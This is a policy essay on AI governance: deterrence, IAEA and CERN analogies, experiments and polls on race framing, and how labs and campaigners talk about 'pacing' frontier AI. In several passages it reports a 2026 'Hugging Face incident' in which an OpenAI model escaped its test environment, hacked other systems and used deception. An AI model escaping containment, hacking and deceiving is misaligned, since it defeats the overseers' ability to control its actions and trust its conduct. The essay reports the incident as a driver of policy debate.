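In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt and Wang had done much to promote the race with China, and Wang had paid for his "AI War" advertisement only weeks earlier. All three expected a rival to sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country control, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They called the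 resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it could deter countries from seeking such control.

The original Manhattan Project escaped sabotage because Germany knew little about it, and the Soviet Union, an ally at the time, preferred to steal its secrets. But the Allies did sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water. A large AI project would be harder to hide than Los Alamos, because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and chips.

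Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. American intelligence overestimated Soviet missiles several times over, even though missiles are large and satellites can photograph them. A government that made a similar mistake about AI could attack a harmless data centre or ignore a dangerous one.

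### An IAEA or a CERN for AI

People who want countries to cooperate on AI cite different precedents. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. Such inspections depend on two conditions: the dangerous technology must need scarce physical inputs, and inspectors must be able to tell peaceful uses from military ones.

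*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that AI, like nuclear technology, depends on scarce inputs, but that its peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate. Advanced models need specialized chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But while a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

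Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful as long as the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public, because a dangerous project could look like work on the next product. Inspectors would still have a better chance of finding a huge training run than of controlling copies of a finished model, but finding training runs would become harder as AI gets cheaper and developers need fewer chips.

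At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and scientists publish their results. A proposal for a "CERN for AI" therefore assumes that the main obstacle is the cost of equipment and that sharing the results is safe. Both assumptions are reasonable for much of AI-assisted science, and the Genesis Mission, with its shared platform and hundreds of research teams, is closer to CERN than to Los Alamos. They are much less reasonable for superintelligence if it could give its owner a decisive military advantage. Some researchers have proposed a single international project to build superintelligence, but the project would need strict security and a ban on competitors, neither of which CERN has.

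The name "CERN" is as flexible as "Manhattan Project". In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a plan for European "AI gigafactories" to CERN, although one of the plan's aims was to help Europe compete.

Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements that limit what countries do with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, without limiting how many either side could have. A similar AI agreement could require countries to warn each other about accidents or the start of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is closer to this kind of agreement than to inspections.

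They also recommend copying the part of the Outer Space Treaty that makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Unlike the Manhattan Project, this model allows private development. But it assumes that the main danger is how people use AI and that governments can deal with accidents after they happen. If a company could lose control of a system while developing it, holding its government responsible afterwards would be too late.

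## How the public responds to messages about the AI race and AI risk

Companies and officials have spent years telling Americans that their country is in an AI race with China, while safety campaigners have warned them that AI could cause a disaster. Most Americans now say they want stricter rules for AI, and many also want their country to lead. It is much less clear whether either side's messages produced these views, because few researchers have compared people who read a message with people who did not.

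### An early experiment on an AI arms race

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that was then part of the University of Oxford, published one of the first such experiments in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. The control group read no article, and each of the others read a short news article with a different message:

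- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China (with a quotation from a national security official).
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war (Elon Musk).
- An arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of everyone (the physicist Stephen Hawking).

Everyone then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it doesn't fall behind China. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that means giving up some advantages.

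Only the Musk article clearly changed an answer. GovAI reports that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which seems to be a change in the average agreement score, not the share of people who changed their minds. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a sample of 2,000 Americans, or about 500 per group. That is enough to detect an effect size of about 0.18, but not 0.11, the average for political metaphors. In every group, 12–14% answered "don't know" to the statement about investment, so the Musk article didn't lower agreement by making people unsure.

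The Hawking article warned of the same catastrophic war but had no clear effect, so it is hard to say why the Musk article had one. The reason could be the speaker, the exact wording or the lack of a hopeful appeal to soften the warning.

The call to stay ahead of China also had no clear effect, but this doesn't show that race language has little effect. Before anyone read an article, the researchers told all four groups that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". Both statements that people rated also mentioned an arms race. The article about staying ahead may have repeated what its readers had just been told. Because everyone had heard that there was a race, the experiment can compare arguments about it but can't measure the effect of race language itself.

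Many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted the United States to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military investment, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05).

### Newer experiments

No later experiment seems to have isolated the effect of calling AI development a race. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a pilot study presented in 2025, Zhang and Zu told 199 Americans that a technology (AI or electric cars) belonged to either their own country, a friendly country or a competitor, and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. People were less willing to encourage foreign technology than American technology, by about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect. But they were responding to a fact about ownership, and a government can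 favour domestic products without being in a race. Zhang and Zu plan a larger study with 2,200 people each in the United States and China.

Experiments have also tested other language about AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as "social progress" than among those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". The comparison doesn't show which frame moved opinion, and "social progress" also implies a benefit that "Pandora's box" does not. In a more recent experiment, describing AI in human terms had no substantial effect on readers' views, although a text that explained its dangers could change them.

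Researchers could easily test the effect of race language directly by giving two groups the same facts about American and Chinese AI, calling the situation a race in only one version, and then asking both groups about safety rules, chip exports and treaties. Until someone does this, polls are the main evidence of what the public thinks of the race.

### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led. RAND funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

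RAND's questions can't support its conclusion that the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority". People can give 10 out of 10 to any number of goals, and RAND didn't ask them to compare AI leadership with anything else or say what they would give up for it.

A year later, enthusiasm was a little lower, though this may be because the question was different. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22–28 June 2026. Asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call it extremely or very important, and people aged 65 or over (56%) were more than twice as likely as those under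 30 (26%). Republicans may have picked up this view from Trump or may already have held it.

Most Americans do not think their country is ahead in AI. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought they were equal, and 33% weren't sure. Trump had claimed a month earlier that the United States was ahead. Americans' doubts predate DeepSeek's success in 2025. In GovAI's earlier survey, 52% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of American research.

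Believing that China leads might make people want to go faster, as the belief in a missile gap did. It could also weaken the case against regulation, because people who think China is already ahead see no lead to protect.

### What people choose when safety has a price

Most people prefer safety to speed when pollsters make them choose. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. These figures add up to 100%, so the poll had no option for undecided people. The options also didn't mention China, so someone who feared losing a race had no particular reason to choose speed.

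The polling firm Change Research asked directly about China in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than didn't. Swartz gives no percentages for this question.

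In an earlier survey by the same firm, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62% wanted strict government rules to make AI "safe and fair", even if that slowed innovation. Only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk from AI. Both options stated a drawback, which is better than asking people whether they like safety. But "safe and fair" is an attractive promise, and the question was worded as if strict rules would deliver it.

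A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. If 62% want strict rules and more than half want to keep the lead, at least 12% must want both, and the real share is probably much higher. These views are consistent, since people can value leadership highly and value safety more. They may also doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead. In a forced choice, respondents have to assume that rules would do so, which is what supporters and opponents of regulation disagree about.

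The alternative on offer can change the answer dramatically. The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 through online panels that people choose to join. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) includes these forced choices, with the remaining people unsure:

| Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
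| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

In the poll, 63% of people supported a temporary ban on more powerful AI, until research showed that the systems were safe, when the only alternative was no regulation. Support was 21% when they could choose safety standards instead. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a lobbyist the second, and a headline about "banning AI" would leave out that the ban was temporary.

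The option that won by the widest margin described standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, and few people would vote against such standards. The choice between required and voluntary reviews is closer to a real dispute, since Trump had signed an order for voluntary ones eight days before the poll began. Voters preferred required reviews by almost three to one.

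Sponsors matter because they choose which alternatives a poll offers. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens, paid for it. But the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has less at stake, found something similar. In its survey of 1,330 adults, two-thirds said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

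The most careful evidence on these trade-offs comes from an experiment in seven countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied these features independently, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices without asking about it directly.

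People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. People in China also chose safety-first proposals more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Respondents overall preferred international rules to national ones, but not in the two countries that are supposedly racing. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to the two countries' dominant positions in AI. Hearing constantly about a rival might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't vary what people had heard about the race. The American result is a reason not to assume that people who support AI safety also support a treaty.

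### Tests of messages about harm

Campaigners who want stricter AI rules study which arguments persuade people, and most of their research concerns harms from AI rather than a race. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, has run the largest randomised tests. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three online experiments with 7,867 adults in total. FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read a short message about AI or no message, then asked about their beliefs and the policies they supported. It ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so the first participants took part before ChatGPT was released.

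The messages were mainly about bias. One said that AI can "amplify" bias in society, and people who read it became more aware that AI isn't automatically objective or accurate. Another described AI as an "echo" of society's biases. When this message also mentioned who holds power, it improved people's understanding that AI can cause harm.

The FrameWorks Institute says its experiments changed what people understood, but does not claim that they changed support for policies such as compulsory audits, which it also asked about. This fits the wider finding that metaphors affect beliefs more than attitudes. The experiments may also have been too small to detect an effect on policy support. The first two divided people into 7 and 13 groups of about 225 people each. With groups that small, researchers would detect an effect of 0.11 only about one time in five. A few of the positive results are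 also likely to be due to chance, because the experiments tested so many messages on so many questions.

In FrameWorks' interviews and focus groups, researchers told participants that AI finds patterns in data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are. This seemed to reassure people who had thought AI might "take over". FrameWorks counts that as a success because it wants the public to think about bias and social justice, but it would be a setback for campaigners worried about superintelligence. The focus groups had only 36 participants, and there was no randomly assigned control group.

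*From Catastrophic to Concrete* addresses these campaigners more directly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Seismic Foundation or the campaign agency Blue State, want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. On 20–21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked from each set the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

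Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18–24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced, but acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. The first explanation also fits poorly with their own results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about death, did moderately well. Unfamiliarity is more plausible, because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have never seen a superintelligent machine take control.

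This method ranks messages against each other, but it doesn't show whether any of them persuaded people, because everyone saw messages and there was no control group. Three messages are also a small sample of each theme. A single message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written warning about extinction could have done the same for existential risk.

People don't always act on the worries they rank highest. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

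People can rank existential risk low, and sign a petition about something else, while still considering it serious. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. But a statement like that is easy to agree with, and this one combined two claims that a person might want to answer separately.

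### A real incident in focus groups

Engagious, a research firm, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not list a sponsor or the number of participants.

The July script used warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable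 persuasive effect".

A real event may persuade people better than a prediction by someone who sells the technology, but Engagious's comparison of the two scripts doesn't establish this. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, so the difference could come from the participants themselves. It could also come from other changes in the August script, which included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

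Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving on to the incident and only then discussing catastrophe, but it didn't compare this order with any other. In July, participants had supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so winning their support may not have required persuading them of the danger.

When the race with China came up, some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Those who did accepted the idea of a contest and concluded, as Randall Forsberg had about nuclear weapons, that both sides should stop together. The result is intriguing, but it comes from an unknown and probably small number of men.

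### Opponents, time and officials

In a real campaign, opponents would reply to these messages. Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development and judged it weak because participants didn't believe its promises about health, food, the economy and tutoring. But none of the arguments Engagious lists mentions China, the subject of the argument that opponents of regulation have used most in Washington. Forced-choice polls include counterarguments, but one clause in a question is a poor substitute for months of advertising.

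These studies also don't show how long a message's effect lasts, because GovAI and FrameWorks questioned people in the same survey in which they read the messages. Trippenbach and colleagues report one discouraging sign: Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk, then fell back to very low levels. This is only a rough measure of interest, since people can remember a warning without searching for it again.

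Even a lasting change in opinion might not affect policy if voters care more about other things. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. An official can safely ignore a large majority on an issue that decides few votes, which may be why Trump could choose voluntary reviews when most voters preferred mandatory ones.

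Evidence about officials is scarce. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Officials often belong to this group, but the researchers weren't studying them. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a study in which legislators found stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects as persuasive as expert information. This suggests that campaigners without technical credentials can still get a hearing, but it doesn't show whether a story would outweigh party loyalty or pressure from a local employer.

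Events may change officials' views as much as messages do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI was higher in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar, and officials were also more pessimistic about its effects on the economy and democracy. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but there was no clear sign that the change over the year differed by party.

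## How AI labs and safety advocates describe frontier development

Much of what voters and officials hear about AI comes from the companies that build the most capable models and from campaigners who want those companies to slow down. For years, both groups have described AI development as a race. In 2026 a new word, "pacing", spread among the labs' staff and then their chief executives.

### How the labs' language changed

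In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing and help if another careful project came close to AGI first. By March 2025, it was using the race to argue for keeping a copyright exemption for American developers. It told the Trump administration that if they lost the exemption while Chinese developers could train on any data, "the race for AI is effectively over".

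OpenAI's tone changed again after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a company statement saying the world might need to do so "at some point in the future".

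Anthropic's favourite phrase is "race to the top", meaning that companies compete on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an interest in this account being believed, but it is plausible when companies compete hard for researchers. The phrase also drops one of the usual implications of a race, because nobody loses when a rival copies a good practice.

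Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its competitors into both (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

Amodei's views on China changed less than the titles of his essays suggest. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" in which democracies would gain an advantage by building AI quickly and denying rivals advanced chips. In a January 2026 essay, he still saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the 2026 essay. Describing AI as a country makes it easy to think of it as a military power that somebody will command.

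In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). The comparison suggests that governments should speed up. By September, he also wanted AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a more capable group of AI agents might do. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China.

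In this plan, the entente still limits how far companies can slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that Amodei would let democracies slow only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. A six-month lead would allow a six-month slowdown. This approach still depends on a claim about the size of the lead, which could be as wrong as the claim of a missile gap was.

### What advocates and staff have asked for

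In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, which warned of an "out-of-control race". Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

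The 2023 statement compares the size of the danger from AI with that of nuclear war and doesn't mention a race. But nuclear war also brings to mind the arms race, the Manhattan Project and international inspectors, and the signatories didn't specify which of these they considered relevant.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, responded to Amodei's entente proposal in October 2024 by calling the contest a "suicide race". He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides would lose this race if either one finished it. Other campaigners have avoided making the contest their main theme. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presents its aim as keeping humans in charge, and its supporters include trade unions and religious groups.

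In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They described the competition literally, as pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and a policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

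### Regulatory capture and a voluntary accord

When labs ask for rules, critics often accuse them of regulatory capture, or trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation. The blogger Rod Trent writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

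Competition law is especially contentious because it can prevent rival labs from agreeing to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be a good idea. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly delay the leading labs, so it would be a poor way to keep out small competitors. But if every lab slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would "change who the front-runner is", a remark Downes (2026) repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The accusation of self-interest therefore fits a general agreement to slow down better than the waiting period.

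The government's main response so far has been a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

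Amodei says the accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so the pacing campaign may have influenced it. But the Hugging Face incident had already given officials a reason to act. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), though he had just agreed to a dialogue with Xi. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining a law for Congress to consider.

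### Accepting the race but redefining winning

Advocates of safer AI development can keep the race metaphor by saying that the winner will be whoever develops AI safely. This version still has a ranking and a rival, but it treats safety as part of competing well. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) takes a similar approach, although it also asks for Chinese restraint in return.

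The case for redefining what it means to "win" the AI race is that American officials under Biden and Trump have had to present even mild rules as ways to stay ahead. Polls also suggest that many Americans want both leadership and safety. But listeners may remember "win" and forget the new definition. Speakers can't control how others define winning, and the two administrations defined it differently.

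A supporter could reply that opponents will bring up the race anyway. When Amodei wrote about pacing, Leavy (2026) replied with *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This is a good reason to prepare an answer about China, but a weaker one for basing the whole case on winning the race.

Tegmark's "suicide race" also accepts the race, but says that nobody can win it. Roussel and colleagues show when this could persuade a self-interested government. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control would be costly enough compared with the benefits of winning, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. (Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium.)

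Warning of a race may backfire by spreading belief in one. An official who believes that China is racing, but not that finishing the race would be fatal, has another reason to hurry. GovAI's experiment can't show how often this happens.

Advocates can reply that Americans have heard about the race for years, so another warning probably changes little. That reply applies less well to officials in Beijing, who may take an American warning as evidence of U.S. plans.

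### Denying that there is a race

There may be no AI race, in which case nobody loses by waiting. This view has some support, since China's published plans don't describe a race to AGI and AI has no agreed finish line. Bauschard asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model while another has better robots or uses AI in more factories, and a small lead may disappear with the next release.

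The leading American companies are competing to build better models, so an advocate who says there is no race will look uninformed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" in which American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

A more careful advocate would say that American companies are racing one another, and that there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. This statement is accurate but longer, and it could become outdated if China changes its policy. It also leaves the race between companies unresolved, since denying that countries are racing does nothing to slow the companies.

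### Pacing, speed limits and shared hazards

Other metaphors have different implications. Pacing suggests a sustainable speed but no change of direction. A speed limit applies to every driver and requires a specific maximum and a way to enforce it. Brakes allow slowing when necessary, which is closest to what the staff asked for in July. A shared hazard, such as a pandemic, gives a country a reason to help its rivals with safety, because their failures could harm it too.

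"Pacing" has at least proved easy to agree on. The July letter had 1,324 signatories from rival companies when Willison (2026) wrote about it, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But these people were also reacting to the Hugging Face incident, so the word may have had little to do with their agreement.

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that pacing frontier AI development is too weak a response. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 wouldn't be enough because the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

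Amodei replies that extra time is now useful. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that current models are a "gold mine" of insight. In Häggström's terms, a slower driver might see the edge in time. The choice between these metaphors depends on whether researchers can learn to control more capable models before companies build them, and neither metaphor helps answer that.

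### Describing the measure

The last option is to use no metaphor and say who must do what, by when, and who will check. Plain descriptions have fewer implications, and the experiments suggest that advocates lose little by giving up metaphors, because the average effect of a metaphor is small. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, who heard no metaphor, preferred required reviews to voluntary ones.

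Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power, so the comparison made the proposal sound stronger than it was.

The main drawback of plain descriptions is that few people will campaign for them. The nuclear freeze spread partly because it was short enough to print on a ballot. Officials who already believe in a race will also judge a dull proposal by whether it slows the country down. Advocates can answer that a short demand can work alongside a detailed one. The freeze lost much of its force in Congress over details that campaigners had left open, so it is better to write the detailed version first.

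### One waiting period in four versions

The differences are easier to see in a single proposal. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The examples below describe a 60-day rule in each of the four ways. The wordings are invented, and the questions are guesses at what an official might ask.

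| Approach | The proposal | What an official might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine winning | America wins the AI race only if it controls what it builds. Labs should wait 60 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. | Will China wait too? How big is our lead? |
| Deny the race | AI has no finish line, so labs can afford to wait 60 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. | Then why are the companies in such a hurry? |
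| Another metaphor | AI that improves AI needs a speed limit: 60 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. | Who enforces the limit? Why not stop altogether? |
| Describe the measure | If a new model beats a lab's previous best by a set margin on agreed tests, the lab may not use it to develop more capable models for 60 days. Outside evaluators test it during that time and report to the government. | Which tests? What happens if the evaluators find a problem? |

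The first version makes a domestic safety rule depend on China, even though a lab could lose control of a model whatever China does. The second starts an argument about whether there is a race before anyone discusses the wait. The speed limit version gets to enforcement quickly but doesn't explain why the number is 60. The last version is the hardest to remember, but any workable law would have to answer its questions.

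A specific number also lets an official check whether the required wait is long enough. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI can rapidly improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Only the longer wait comes close to that, and the real delay would be shorter than these totals because labs could keep doing research with their older models. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

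### Guidance for labs

No experiment has compared these four approaches, so there is little basis for claiming that one will persuade more people than the others. The case for accuracy is stronger, especially for labs, because foreign governments and competitors may act on what labs say.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more likely to race when they are close together, when winning brings a large advantage and when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Labs make public claims about all three. A company that says China is just behind, and that the first to build superintelligence will dominate, may give both governments a reason to hurry. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

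Governments need to know about dangerous capabilities, so labs shouldn't hide them. But when a lab claims that a rival is ahead or close behind, it should say what it measured, when, how uncertain the result is, and whether it means a race between companies or between countries. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the lab should correct it publicly.

Labs should take the same care in private briefings. In 2017, Altman warned intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" without any public check of the claim. Labs should also avoid citing China to support requests that have little to do with security, such as looser copyright rules, because officials may then discount a real warning.

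### Guidance for advocates

Advocates have less influence on what rival labs do, but they depend more on trust. They would do well to start with the measure they want and the harm it would prevent, then add a metaphor if it fits what they are asking for. Someone who wants a complete halt shouldn't call it pacing, because a 14-day wait also counts as pacing. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons should say whether they mean the scale of the danger or the need for inspections.

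They should also spend more effort on the proposal than on its wording, since metaphors have a small average effect and won't get a bill through a Congress that doesn't want it. A campaign that plans to rely on one phrase can test it cheaply against plain language, asking people about treaties and safety rules as well as their general concern.

A persuasive metaphor can do harm if it gets the facts wrong. According to one adviser, talk of a missile gap limited what Kennedy's officials dared to propose even after they knew the claim was false. Safety advocates could create the same problem for themselves if they exaggerate China's progress to win money for safety research, because the result may be a crash programme to build AGI instead.
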